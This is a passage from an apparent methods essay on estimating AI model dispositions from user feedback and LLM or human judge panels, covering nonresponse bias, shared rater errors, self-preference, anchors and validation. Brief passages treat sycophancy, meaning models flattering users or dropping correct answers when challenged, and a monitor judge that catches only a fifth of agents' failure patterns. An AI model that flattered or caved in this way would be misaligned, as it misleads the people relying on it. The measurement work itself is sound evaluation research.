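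Morandi and Viswanathan tested the method on a public collection of replies that GPT-4 had already scored. They counted a score of 7 out of 10 or higher as satisfactory, hid the scores, and simulated users who were up to ten times as likely to respond when dissatisfied. The true share of satisfactory replies was 62.5%.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw share of positive feedback | 26.2% | not given |
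| Inverse-probability weighting by topic | 37.9% | not given |
| Bayesian, equal response rates within each topic | 36.4% | 33.1–39.5% |
| Bayesian, unequal response rates, the same for all topics | 84.7% | 83.2–86.0% |
| Bayesian, response rates differ by topic, weak priors | 30.0% | 14.0–52.7% |
| Bayesian, response rates differ by topic, informed priors | 54.8% | 37.6–72.0% |

Only the last interval contains the true value. In 50 simulations, the informed version's interval contained the true value every time, but the intervals were typically 40 points wide and the estimate was too low in 45 simulations. The correction can also increase the error. When satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to respond, the corrected estimate was off by 12.5 points and the raw share by 2.5.

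The test favoured the priors because the simulation drew satisfied users' response rates evenly from 2% to 12%, which averages 7%, the centre of the prior. Real response rates could be much further from what the analyst assumes.

Morandi and Viswanathan suggest setting the priors for a new service from its own counts, assuming that about half the replies are satisfactory. In the example with 24 thumbs-up and 36 thumbs-down, this gives an *r*₊ of 4.8% and an *r*₋ of 7.2%. Putting those rates back into the equations gives a *q* of 50%, as it would for any counts. They argue that this isn't circular because the priors are wide enough to allow other values, but the estimate still starts from 50% because of the assumption, not because of anything users reported.

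Checking how well a statistical model predicts the feedback doesn't solve the problem either. The version with equal response rates missed the truth by 26 points but predicted the feedback almost as well as the informed version.

It is better to also collect some ratings from a random sample of users. If 80% of the sample answers and 70% of those are satisfied, the true share of satisfied users is between 56%, if everyone who didn't answer is dissatisfied, and 76%, if they are all satisfied. Sampling error widens that range a little, but it is still far narrower than 2.4% to 96.4%. People can also label a random sample of conversations to check the corrected estimate directly.

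### Complaints about Claude in August 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a case in which users' complaints were right but hard to interpret. On August 5, a routing fault began sending about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong type of server, which degraded the replies. Some users complained early in the month, but Anthropic had difficulty distinguishing their reports from normal variation in feedback. Two more faults followed on August 25 and 26. On August 29, a routine change in how the company spread requests across servers made the misrouting more common, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

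The early signal was weak because few requests were misrouted. Suppose, using invented rates, that 1% of ordinary requests and 3% of misrouted ones lead to a complaint. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall complaint rate rises only from 1% to 1.016%. With 16% misrouted, it rises to 1.32%, which is much easier to notice.

The complaints also contradicted one another. Once a request had reached the wrong server, the user's follow-up messages were likely to go there too, so some people had a run of bad replies while others saw nothing wrong. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Weighting the complaints by age or topic wouldn't have explained the contradictions, because they depended on which server handled the request, and users couldn't see that. Anyone collecting feedback should therefore record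 the server, software version and time of each reply, so that a fault in the equipment isn't mistaken for a disposition of the model.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported. Specific examples from users helped the company isolate the faults, and it now plans to test quality continuously on the live service. Complaints helped engineers decide what to investigate, but they couldn't show how many replies were affected.

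### Whether group differences are bias

Post-stratification estimates what a population would say, including its mistakes. If older raters are simply more severe, the 42% in the first example reflects the age mix just as the 54% did, and the analyst should correct for severity instead. If older people see different behaviour from the model, or apply a different but reasonable standard, removing the difference would discard information.

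Researchers on workplace ratings have argued for decades about whether differences between raters are error. Lance, Hoffman and colleagues (2008) contrast two views in *Rater source factors represent important subcomponents of the criterion construct space*. On the "normative accuracy" view, each employee has one true score, and a rating is that score plus rater bias and noise. On the "ecological" view, which they defend, bosses, peers and subordinates see different parts of an employee's behaviour, so their ratings can differ and all be valid.

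If the distinctive part of supervisors' ratings is only bias, it shouldn't correlate with independent measures of performance. In a study of 261 US Air Force mechanics, Lance and other researchers compared the distinctive part of each rater group's ratings with the mechanics' aptitude, technical school grades, job knowledge and experience. Eight of 16 correlations were statistically significant in the predicted direction, while chance alone would produce about one at most. A study of 1,017 people in six other Air Force specialties gave similar results.

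This is good evidence that the differences aren't pure bias, but it doesn't rule out some bias. A supervisor who knew a mechanic's school grades might have let them influence the rating.

Lance and colleagues also cite a study in which differences between parents' and teachers' reports of children's ADHD symptoms persisted over three months. Its researchers concluded that the children behaved differently at home and at school. That evidence is weaker, because the differences would also persist if a parent always exaggerated.

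*Perspectivist* researchers similarly argue for keeping each rater's judgments when labeling data to train and test AI, instead of merging them into one answer, because people can reasonably disagree about what counts as, say, racism. In *Modeling Multi-Rater Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT*, Cucco, Fontanella and colleagues (2026) had ten people label the same 3,000 social media comments about immigration as racist or not. Agreement was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.389. The strictest person called 1,575 comments racist, and the most lenient called 379 racist.

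A statistical model that estimated the number of groups from the data divided the ten people into groups of six and four. Each group had its own scale of racism, and the two scales correlated at 0.60. Both groups included tolerant and strict people, so the groups didn't differ just in strictness. The two groups disagreed most about politically charged comments.

All ten people read the same comments, so they can't have disagreed because they saw different material. They also had similar social and demographic backgrounds, so post-stratification by age or ethnicity wouldn't have captured the disagreement. But ten raters is a small sample, and the existence of two scales doesn't show that both are equally reasonable.

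### Having both groups rate the same transcripts

For AI models, a simple experiment can separate different behaviour from different judgment. The analyst collects conversations from younger and older users, then has new raters of both ages score all of them. The original gap of 30 points in perceived warmth might divide like this:

| | Younger users' conversations | Older users' conversations |
|---|---|---|
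| **Younger raters** | 60% | 35% |
| **Older raters** | 55% | 30% |

Here 25 of the 30 points come from the conversations and 5 from the raters. The model does behave less warmly with older users, or in the situations they bring to it, and a single overall rate would hide this. If both columns had shown 60% for younger raters and 30% for older ones, the whole gap would have come from the raters. New raters are preferable because people who took part in a conversation, unlike strangers, know what they wanted from it.

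If the raters cause the gap, the analyst still has to find out whether they made errors or applied different standards. For honesty, transcripts with planted false statements can help, because a group that misses them is making errors. Warmth has no such answer key, but the analyst can define it more precisely and see whether the gap shrinks, which would suggest that the groups had understood the question differently. The analyst can also check whether each group's ratings predict something that matters to that group, such as which assistant its members keep using. If the gap remains and both groups' ratings predict these outcomes well, reporting two rates is more informative than reporting one average.

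### Cultural consensus theory

Anthropologists faced the same question when people they interviewed gave different answers about their own culture. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) introduced *cultural consensus theory*, which tests whether a group's answers fit a single answer key. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) compares the theory to working out the answers to an exam while grading the people who took it.

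The theory assumes that everyone shares one answer key, that people answer independently, and that all the questions are equally difficult. Each person either knows an answer, with a probability called *competence* (*D*), or guesses. For yes-or-no questions, this means that

2 × (share of matching answers) − 1 = *D*ᵢ × *D*ⱼ

In one example, two students gave the same answer to 34 of 40 questions, or 85%, so the product of their competences was about 0.70. With three or more people, there are enough pairs to estimate each person's competence.

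The test for a single key uses *eigenvalues*, which measure how much of the agreement each underlying pattern accounts for. One shared key should produce one large eigenvalue and several small ones. The usual rule of thumb is that the largest should be at least three times the second largest.

Romney and colleagues tried this on 41 students who answered 40 general-knowledge questions. The first two eigenvalues were 13.95 and 2.71, a ratio of about 5. The competence estimates correlated at 0.93 with estimates from the real answer key. The shared answer key that the method recovered was correct on 39 of the 40 questions and wrong on the other because most of the students believed that the star of the film *Spartacus* was named Burton.

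The 3-to-1 rule is only a rough guide. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) reports ratios between 2.62 and 2.81 for four of its eight data sets, and the consensus model still performed well on them. *Analyzing Cultural Consensus with Proportional Reduction in Error (PRE)* (Lacy and Snodgrass, 2016) proposes checking instead how well the estimated answer key and competences predict people's answers.

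The rule can also miss a second key. Anders, Oravecz and Batchelder (2014), in *Cultural consensus theory for continuous responses*, show that the correlation between two raters is the product of three numbers: each rater's correlation with their own group's key, and the correlation between the two keys. For two equally large groups of equally competent raters, ignoring noise, it follows that

first eigenvalue / second eigenvalue = (1 + *c*) / (1 − *c*)

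where *c* is the correlation between the keys. The ratio is 1 if the keys are unrelated and 3 if *c* is 0.5. With a correlation of 0.60, like the one between the two scales of racism, it would be 4. Two such groups would pass the test for a single key even though they disagreed about many cases.

Anders and colleagues' method allows several keys and assigns each rater to one. It also estimates whether a rater shifts all scores up or down and how much of the scale the rater uses, so the analyst doesn't mistake a severe rater for one with a different key. The analyst fits versions with one, two or more keys and checks which reproduces the eigenvalue pattern of the real ratings. Applying the method to ratings of AI models requires members of each group to score many of the same transcripts.

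Raters can also pass the test because they are nearly copies of one another. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) applied the test to panels of four personas, played by the same language model, for each of 20 countries. Every panel passed, with a median ratio of 22 or 23 depending on the language model. The personas shared an answer key, but this doesn't show that people in those countries would give the same answers.

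AI raters may be poor stand-ins for groups that are hard to recruit. In *Carefully Considering Culture*, Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) asked ten language models to answer a values survey as people from ten countries would, using six prompts for each model. On science and technology, the models agreed with one another more than people did, yet their consensus matched people's on only 36% of questions for culturally diverse countries and 48% for more homogeneous ones. On corruption, their consensus matched people's on at least 80% of questions, but they again agreed with one another more than people did. An analyst who used such answers to fill a gap in the sample would underestimate how much members of the missing group disagree with one another, and might also get the group's majority view wrong.

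## Errors that raters share

Most of the students who took Romney and colleagues' quiz named the same wrong actor as the star of *Spartacus*, and the mistake showed up only when their answers were compared with the real answer key. Raters of AI models can also share mistakes, and there is usually no answer key for a disposition such as flattery.

### Why ratings alone cannot reveal a shared error

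Leave noise aside and treat a rating as the sum of a model's true score *m* and the rater's bias *b*. Now add a constant *c* to every rater's bias and subtract it from every model's score:

predicted rating = *m* + *b*

(*m* − *c*) + (*b* + *c*) = *m* + *b*

If Model A averages 7 for avoiding flattery, it may deserve a 7, or it may deserve a 6 and have raters who are all 1 point too generous. Both explanations predict the same ratings, so collecting more ratings can't show which is right. The same problem arises when scores are measured in logits.

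An error directed at one model is just as hard to detect, and it can change the ranking. Suppose every rater has heard that Model A is honest and gives it *c* extra points. With *i* for the model-by-rater interaction, and *c* applied only to Model A,

(*m* − *c*) + *b* + (*i* + *c*) = *m* + *b* + *i*

Analysts usually require the rater-by-model interactions for each model to average zero across raters. If raters all know a model's reputation and it affects their ratings, this convention attributes the whole effect to the model itself. Hiding the models' names removes this error, but a style that raters recognise can still bias them.

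Yes-or-no reports have the same problem. The Dawid-Skene model divides transcripts into the two groups that best explain the raters' agreement. If every rater misses smooth flattery, the groups will be blatant flattery and everything else, and all the raters will look accurate.

*Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) shows what can be learned from the distribution of each judge's scores without true answers. For yes-or-no answers, a judge ranks the models correctly if it has the same error rates on all of them and flags real cases more often than others. These distributions don't determine the true rates, however many judges there are. If a judge flags 30% of Model A's replies and 40% of Model B's, the true rates could be 30% and 40% if the judge makes no errors, or 60% and 80% if it misses half the real cases and flags nothing else. Dawid-Skene can estimate the rates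 only because it also uses agreement between judges on individual transcripts and assumes that their errors are independent.

With three or more levels, even the order isn't identifiable in general. In this invented example, one judge with the same error rates on both models gives scores from 1 to 3:

| | Scores of 1, 2 and 3 | True average if half the replies that deserve a 3 get a 2 | True average if half the replies that deserve a 1 get a 2 |
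|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30%, 40%, 30% | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Model B | 20%, 60%, 20% | 2.2 | 1.8 |

Model A is better if the judge is reluctant to give top scores, but Model B is better if the judge is reluctant to give bottom scores. Vossler and colleagues recommend stating such assumptions as priors and checking whether the ranking stays the same when the priors change.

### Where shared errors come from

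Language models learn from much of the same text and go through similar training afterwards, so model judges from different companies can miss the same things. Human raters share stereotypes, such as mistaking a confident tone for honesty. A flaw in the instructions affects both. If the scoring guide says that specific praise is never flattery, every rater who follows it will pass a model that flatters in detail.

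Raters also copy each other. Someone who has read ten complaints about an assistant may find the same fault in its next reply, and the eleventh complaint then adds little evidence. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports a similar effect in LLM judges that see earlier scores.

Judges may favour their own model family. Leaving out a judge's scores for its own replies doesn't solve this, because the judge may still favour other models in the family. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites several studies that found such a preference, including one that adjusted for the quality of the replies.

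Using a different kind of judge doesn't necessarily remove shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared a decision model called Jev with panels of language models. Jev misjudged 83 answers with high confidence, and on 82 of them the median verdict of three language models matched Jev's wrong verdict. Some of the labels may have been wrong, which would make every accurate judge appear to make the same error.

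### The effective number of votes

When the right answers are known, an analyst can measure how far errors coincide. Let *r* be the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. If each judge's error has variance *V*, the average of *n* judges has an error variance of

(*V* / *n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Independent judges would have a variance of *V* divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that would be equally precise:

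effective number of votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

| Correlation of errors | 3 judges | 9 judges | 100 judges | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.44 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.3 |

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.44 are worth two, and no number of similar judges can be worth more than 1/*r*, or 2.3.

A high effective number doesn't rule out shared bias. Correlation measures whether errors rise and fall together from one reply to the next, so an error of exactly 1 point on every reply doesn't affect it. The formula also uses only the average correlation. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that when errors are concentrated in a subgroup of judges, the measured correlation can fall while majority decisions become less reliable.

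### Attempts to restore independence

In Kohli's study, nine judges classified 1,000 pairs of sentences. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority view of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which made the panel equivalent to 2.18 independent judges (95% interval 2.07 to 2.31). All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, but if their errors had been independent, this would be expected on fewer than one. The panel's unanimous answers were wrong 9% of the time.

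Kohli then tried to make the errors less alike:

| Change | Effective votes |
|---|---|
| None | 2.18 |
| Reworded instructions | 2.17 |
| Answers listed in reverse order | 2.15 |
| More randomness (temperature 0.5) | 2.17 |
| Judges reason step by step before answering | 1.94 |
| Only the best judge from each family | 1.93 |

In each of the three most correlated pairs, the two judges came from different companies. The highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The panel was worth 2.35 votes on a second set of sentence pairs and 2.48 on a test of everyday reasoning. On RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two replies, the correlation was 0.44 and the panel was worth 1.99 votes. The best single judge beat the panel's majority vote on these three sets and came within 0.2 points of it on the original set, though finding the best judge requires knowing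 the correct answers.

Kohli found that item difficulty, which can make even independent judges fail together, explained only 7% to 14% of the panel's shortfall on the original task. Difficulty was measured by how much people disagreed. Ten people's labels were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the judges' labels. This comparison favours people because their majority answer was defined as correct, so an error that most of them shared would count as correct.

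Hossain and colleagues found that three newer models, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were each 91% to 93% accurate on RewardBench pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to 1.41 independent votes. Ten judges, made by giving five small open models two prompts each, were equivalent to about 3.5.

Some of the frontier judges' correlation may come from wrong labels. If 4% of labels were wrong and each judge independently erred in 4% of cases, each would appear to be about 92% accurate, and their apparent errors would correlate at about 0.46. Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10% of labels at random, and the correlation hardly changed. But they report this for the ten small-model judges, whose errors were so common that wrong labels made little difference.

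Raising a panel's number of effective votes doesn't guarantee better decisions. Adding five small judges to six frontier ones raised that number from 1.9 to 3.8, but the larger panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok.

Adding copies of the same model helps even less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), juries of copies of a single Qwen3 model had error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 on one test. Going from one vote to five raised the smallest model's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Juries that mixed model families but used the same prompt also gained less than they would have if their errors had been independent.

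Evidence of a different kind can help even if the effective number doesn't change. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, Shu (2026) took panels that judged computer code and replaced one vote with the result of running the code's tests. The effective number stayed about the same, but accuracy rose by 10 to 23 percentage points on decisions with a one-vote margin, the only ones that replacing a single vote can change.

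Shared errors also make differences between AI models look more certain than they are. Hossain and colleagues drew samples of 100 pairs, each rated by ten judges, and tested whether one set of replies was better. In up to 28% of samples, a test that treated all 1,000 votes as independent found a significant difference, while one that treated each pair as a single observation did not. Averaging the votes on each reply before calculating the margin of error avoids this mistake.

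### Ising models

Statistical models can allow for some dependence between raters' errors. Suppose two judges are each right 70% of the time, a third is right 80%, and a reply is as likely to be flattering as not before they judge it. The first two say that it flatters, and the third says it doesn't. If all three err independently, the probability of flattery is 58%. If the second judge always copies the first, their two votes count as one, and the probability is 37%.

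Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, estimate such links from the votes. Ising models come from physics, where they describe how neighbouring magnets align. Let *v*ⱼ be 1 if judge *j* says yes and 0 otherwise. For each true answer, the probability of a set of votes is proportional to

exp(sum over judges of *h*ⱼ*v*ⱼ + sum over pairs of *W*ⱼₖ*v*ⱼ*v*ₖ)

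The number *h*ⱼ is judge *j*'s own tendency to say yes, which depends on the true answer. The coupling *W*ⱼₖ is the extra tendency of judges *j* and *k* to say yes together. A coupling of 0.69 doubles the odds that one says yes when the other does. If all the couplings are zero, the judges are conditionally independent.

In the simpler version, the couplings between judges are the same whatever the true answer, and the best decision is still a weighted vote, with weights adjusted for the couplings. In the fuller version, the couplings differ between the two true answers, so the degree of agreement is itself evidence. For example, judges might split at random on honest replies but nearly all vote the same way on flattering ones. The degree of agreement would then be strong evidence of which kind of reply they were judging, even though any single vote would be weak evidence.

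Balasubramanian and colleagues compared these versions with a plain majority and with a weighted vote that assumes independence, as Dawid-Skene does. Ten judges, from OpenAI's small open model to Claude Opus 4.5, checked whether passages answered a question, whether comments were toxic and whether news summaries were correct. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote, assuming independence | Ising, same couplings | Ising, separate couplings |
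|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 80.4 | 82.0 | 89.9 | 91.2 |
| Toxicity | 69.5 | 69.4 | 78.0 | 79.2 |
| Summaries | 56.1 | 73.7 | 80.6 | 80.1 |

These gains are much larger than those from the methods Kohli tried, most of which assume independence. But the tasks differ, and the majority vote was a weak baseline on summaries, about half of which were correct and where guessing would score 50%.

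The method assumes that links between pairs of judges account for all the dependence among them. It also needs plenty of data, because with ten judges the fuller version has 111 numbers to estimate, compared with 21 under independence. The researchers used 1,000 to 3,000 items per task. Most importantly, the method assumes that the hidden answer behind the votes is the one the analyst wants, so if all the judges mistake polish for honesty, it will estimate polish instead of honesty.

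### Separating quality from length

Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, deal with a more specific kind of shared error, in which something other than quality, such as length, raises many judges' scores at once. Statisticians call such an influence a *confounder*. For numerical scores, the method works in four steps:

1. For each pair of judges, it calculates how closely their scores move together once the other judges' scores are held fixed.
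2. It splits this pattern into links between particular pairs of judges and a few hidden factors that affect many judges.
3. It takes the strongest factor to be quality and treats the rest as confounders.
4. It weights the judges by how strongly their scores reflect the quality factor.

The third step is to assume that quality is the strongest influence the judges share, which can't be tested using the scores. If the judges agree more about length, the method will treat length as quality and remove some of the real quality as a confounder. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated replies to choose the right factor when the assumption is in doubt.

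A second version, for yes-or-no answers and preferences, divides the judges into three groups and recovers the factors from how the groups' answers vary together. It requires the groups' errors to be independent once quality and the confounder are fixed.

The researchers used 11 to 20 small judges, with up to 14 billion parameters. The figures are again percentages of correct answers:

| Task | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene | CARE, first version | CARE, second version |
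|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena votes | 51.7 | 54.6 | 58.0 | 56.4 |
| Toxic comments | 69.1 | 73.5 | 77.8 | 74.9 |
| Better reply (PKU) | 70.1 | 55.1 | 69.1 | 77.9 |
| Safer reply (PKU) | 69.8 | 54.8 | 69.0 | 73.1 |
| Preferred reply (SHP) | 62.6 | 61.2 | 54.3 | 69.5 |
| Preferred summary | 60.0 | 70.5 | 69.5 | 81.4 |

The second version beat both older methods every time, although MACE was slightly better than either version on safer replies, at 73.5%. The first version lost to a plain majority on three of the six tasks, but it had the smallest error on all six of the other sets, which had numerical scores. The paper's largest reported improvement, 26.8%, is over the majority's score. The improvement over a plain average, the more natural comparison for numerical scores, was about 9% on the same data.

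Zhao and colleagues also used replies to which other researchers had added a fake citation. On a ten-point scale, the citation typically moved the plain average by 0.33 points and CARE's estimate by 0.23, so CARE reduced the bias but left most of it.

### Self-preference and real quality

*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to score its own model's replies too high. *Skewed Score*, from the UK AI Security Institute, estimates it in the same regression as the models' scores:

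latent score = average + grader effect + model effect + grader-by-model effect

Thresholds convert the latent score into a grade from 1 to 10, as in the graded Rasch model. In the simulated worked example, a human and two judges grade two models, each from the same family as one of the judges. Judge A scores the model from its own family higher than the other model, but the intervals of the two estimates partly overlap, so a firm conclusion would need more data.

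*Quantifying Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, a later version of the paper, describes the framework as a way to correct biases as well as detect them. Correction needs a grader whom the analyst trusts, as these invented averages show:

| | Model A | Model B | Model A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Judge B | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Human | 7 | 6 | 1 |

The leads that the two judges give Model A differ by 2 points, so their biases toward their own models add up to 2 points. Based on the judges' ratings alone, Model A could be 2 points better, if only Judge B is biased, or no better, if only Judge A is biased. If the human is right that Model A leads by 1 point, each judge favours its own model by 1 point.

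A judge that often prefers its own replies may just write better ones. Comparing different judges' opinions of the same reply rules out this explanation. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) did this for answers to medical questions and found that every judge ranked its own answers higher than other judges did, by 0.32 to 2.94 places. The two GPT judges favored their own answers most, although those answers came second and fourth in overall quality. The order of the judges by self-preference changed when the study used raw scores or win rates instead of ranks, partly because half a point means less from a generous judge than from a strict one.

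Another way to rule out that a judge prefers its own replies because they are better is to look only at questions that have known answers and that the judge got wrong. If it votes for its own reply over a correct one, the vote is a mistake. But the mistake may come from lack of ability rather than bias, since a judge that can't solve a problem will also have trouble marking it.

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) separated a judge's preference for its own replies from its general tendency to vote for wrong ones. They replaced the judge's wrong reply with another model's wrong reply to the same question and measured how often the judge voted for that one. They counted as self-preference only the amount by which the judge favored its own wrong reply over the other model's. On reading questions that Llama 4 Scout had got wrong, it gave its own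 reply a 35.3% chance of being better, but only 6.5 points of that were excess. Qwen 2.5 7B gave its own wrong replies 30.0%, which was 6.5 points less than it gave other models' wrong replies. The excess was larger for Gemma 2 9B on general questions, at 22.9 points of an apparent bias of 43.5.

Across 16 models and nine data sets, this control accounted for about 90% of the self-preference that earlier methods measured. About half of the results remained statistically significant, so self-preference exists but is much smaller than it had seemed.

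Someone ranking models should still be careful with a judge that doesn't favour its own replies, because its own model can gain an advantage anyway. All of the judge's own wrong answers are on questions it can't solve, where it marks badly. Some of another model's wrong answers will be on questions the judge can solve, and it will catch more of those.

### How anchors break the tie

Ratings alone aren't enough to measure a bias that raters share, so analysts use anchors, which are replies whose correct scores are known. If raters give an average of 7 to anchors that deserve a 6, the shared bias is 1 point, and analysts can subtract it from the scores of other replies.

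The number of anchors needed depends on how much the panel's error varies from reply to reply. If the difference between its average score and the true score has a standard deviation of 1 point, *k* anchors estimate the shared bias to within 1.96/√*k* points, with 95% confidence. Sixteen anchors give about ±0.5 points and 62 give ±0.25. Estimating a bias specific to one model requires anchors from that model. Measuring the difference in bias between two models to within half a point takes about 31 anchors from each.

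Yes-or-no reports need enough anchors of both kinds. A judge that correctly passes all three of its non-flattering anchors could still have a specificity as low as 37%, because a judge with that specificity would pass all three 5% of the time. If it passes 30 out of 30, the lower limit is about 90%. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports this problem with a judge that checked whether recommended items were in a catalogue. For the film catalogue, people had labelled only three titles as missing, and the Rogan-Gladen correction gave negative rates in three of four cases.

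Anchors also fail when they differ from the cases being measured. Suppose a judge catches 95% of the blatant flattery in the anchors but only 60% of the subtler flattery in ordinary use, and wrongly flags 10% of honest replies in both settings. If 30% of ordinary replies flatter, the judge flags 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 10% = 25% of them. Correcting this with the anchors' sensitivity gives (0.25 − 0.10) / (0.95 − 0.10), or about 18%, which is further from the true 30% than the uncorrected 25%.

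Published corrections often have to assume that this hasn't happened. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* measured its judge's error rates on a sample that included no pairs of comments written entirely by people, then applied those rates to such pairs. The researchers call this assumption plausible but untested. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge that monitored AI agents handling transactions. The judge caught about a fifth of the known failure patterns, but that isn't the share of faulty conversation turns it caught, so the paper offers its corrected rates only as an illustration. It also warns that when a judge reports no problems, the true rate can't be bounded without independent human data.

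The true answers must come from a source that doesn't share the raters' error. In the catalogue study, the form showed people the judge's verdict while they labelled, which could have biased their answers towards it. Safer sources include facts that anyone can check, such as planted false statements, and models built to show a known behaviour.

When human ratings are the standard, correcting an LLM judge brings it closer to people, including their mistakes. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a judge's latent score as a multiple of the human one plus the effects of features such as length. The method uses a small set of human labels to estimate these effects and then removes them. The paper advises against removing the effect of length altogether, because people may like longer replies too. Keeping preferences that people share with the judge makes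 sense for predicting what people prefer, but it is a drawback for measuring flattery, since people may enjoy being flattered and score it as warmth.

### Calibrating a whole panel

An organisation with a few hundred anchors and dozens of judges could use the anchors to pick the best judges or to correct the whole panel. In theory, even weak judges should add information to a corrected panel. A judge that is wrong 70% of the time is as informative as one that is right 70% of the time, if the analyst knows to reverse its answers. A mediocre judge's disagreement can also indicate that a case is uncertain.

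*Calibrate, Don't Curate* compared full panels of judges with only their most accurate members on four benchmarks, with 38 to 174 judges each. The measure was log loss, which penalises confident wrong answers and is 0 for a perfect forecast. Without correction, the most accurate judges did better than the full panel. On JudgeBench, a set of 350 difficult comparisons, the best five together chose the right reply 79% of the time and the full panel 74%. After a correction that used half of each benchmark's labels, the full panel had a lower loss than the best five on all four benchmarks. On RewardBench 2, its loss was 0.006, compared with 0.013 for the best five. On the original RewardBench, the full panel needed 75 labels to bring its loss down to 0.01, and the best five needed more than 300. The main exception was LLMBar, where the ten best judges did at least as well as a full panel that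 included two judges worse than chance.

These losses are surprisingly low. The full panel's corrected loss on JudgeBench was 0.016, so it typically gave the right reply a probability of about 98%, although it had chosen the wrong one in 26% of cases before correction. Rescaling a panel's probabilities can't normally remove so many errors. The right reply may have been coded the same way in most pairs, which the correction could have learned without using the judges' outputs. The theoretical argument for keeping weak judges doesn't depend on these figures, but it requires enough labels to learn each judge's habits.

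Hossain and colleagues used a small trusted set to choose between majority voting and methods that discount shared errors. The procedure chose majority voting for each of eight collections of factual claims. Better judges can't entirely replace true labels. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt that if a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no correction can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half.

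## Testing the estimate against behaviour and reporting it

An estimate can fit the ratings well and have a narrow interval while measuring an error that all the raters share. A test has to predict something that played no part in producing the estimate. Here are four such tests, from the weakest to the strongest:

| Test | Errors it can expose | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the ratings of a held-out rater | Noise mistaken for a disposition, or a statistical model that fits only the raters it has seen | Any error that the held-out rater makes too |
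| Repeat the study with new raters | Quirks of the first panel | Errors common to both panels, and faults in the scenarios or instructions |
| Predict behaviour in new scenarios | A tendency confined to the original scenarios, or ratings that have little to do with behaviour | A bias that also affects the measure of the new behaviour |
| Recover a behaviour deliberately given to a model | Blindness or bias that all the raters share | Trouble with subtler, naturally occurring forms of the behaviour |

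The weak tests also take the least effort to run, so they should come first. If the estimate fails one, that is a good reason to stop, though passing proves little.

### Held-out ratings and new raters

To test the statistical model on one rater, Ruth, the analyst fits it to everyone else's ratings and just enough of hers to estimate her severity, then predicts the rest of her ratings. The predictions should be more accurate than guessing her average score every time. But if smooth flattery fools Ruth as easily as it fools the other raters, the analyst could predict her scores accurately even when the estimate of the AI model's disposition is wrong.

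The held-out ratings must also be new. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), which tests predictions of models' choices in games, keeps all repetitions of a scenario together when splitting the data, so that none can help predict the others. One of its tests also removes training examples with the same payoffs as the held-out ones. With ratings, the analyst should likewise keep together all replies to one prompt and all repeat scores of one reply.

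A second panel is most informative when its raters are of a different kind from the first panel's, such as people instead of AI models. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) had three AI judges rate 2,500 replies on five traits and 151 people rate 300 of those replies. Across the 25 models, the two panels' average scores correlated at 0.51.

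That is better than it looks, because people's average scores were noisy. Even a perfect predictor's correlation with a noisy measure can't exceed the square root of its reliability. The reliabilities ranged from 0.31 to 0.62, so the highest possible correlations were between about 0.55 and 0.78. But both panels used the same rating statements, so a fault in those statements could have misled both.

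### Behaviour in new scenarios

The best behaviour to predict is one that can be measured without raters. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) measured sycophancy by how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected. The questions have known answers, so the measure doesn't depend on anyone's idea of flattery. But giving in to objections isn't quite the same disposition as flattery, since a model could praise bad poems and still keep its correct answer to a chemistry question.

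Checking ratings against a countable behaviour can also favour raters who rely on that behaviour as a cue. In Contreras's study, ratings of verbosity correlated with word count at 0.87 for judges and 0.44 for people. But the trait also included disclaimers, preambles and unrequested offers, so word count measures only part of it, and the judges may simply have paid more attention to length.

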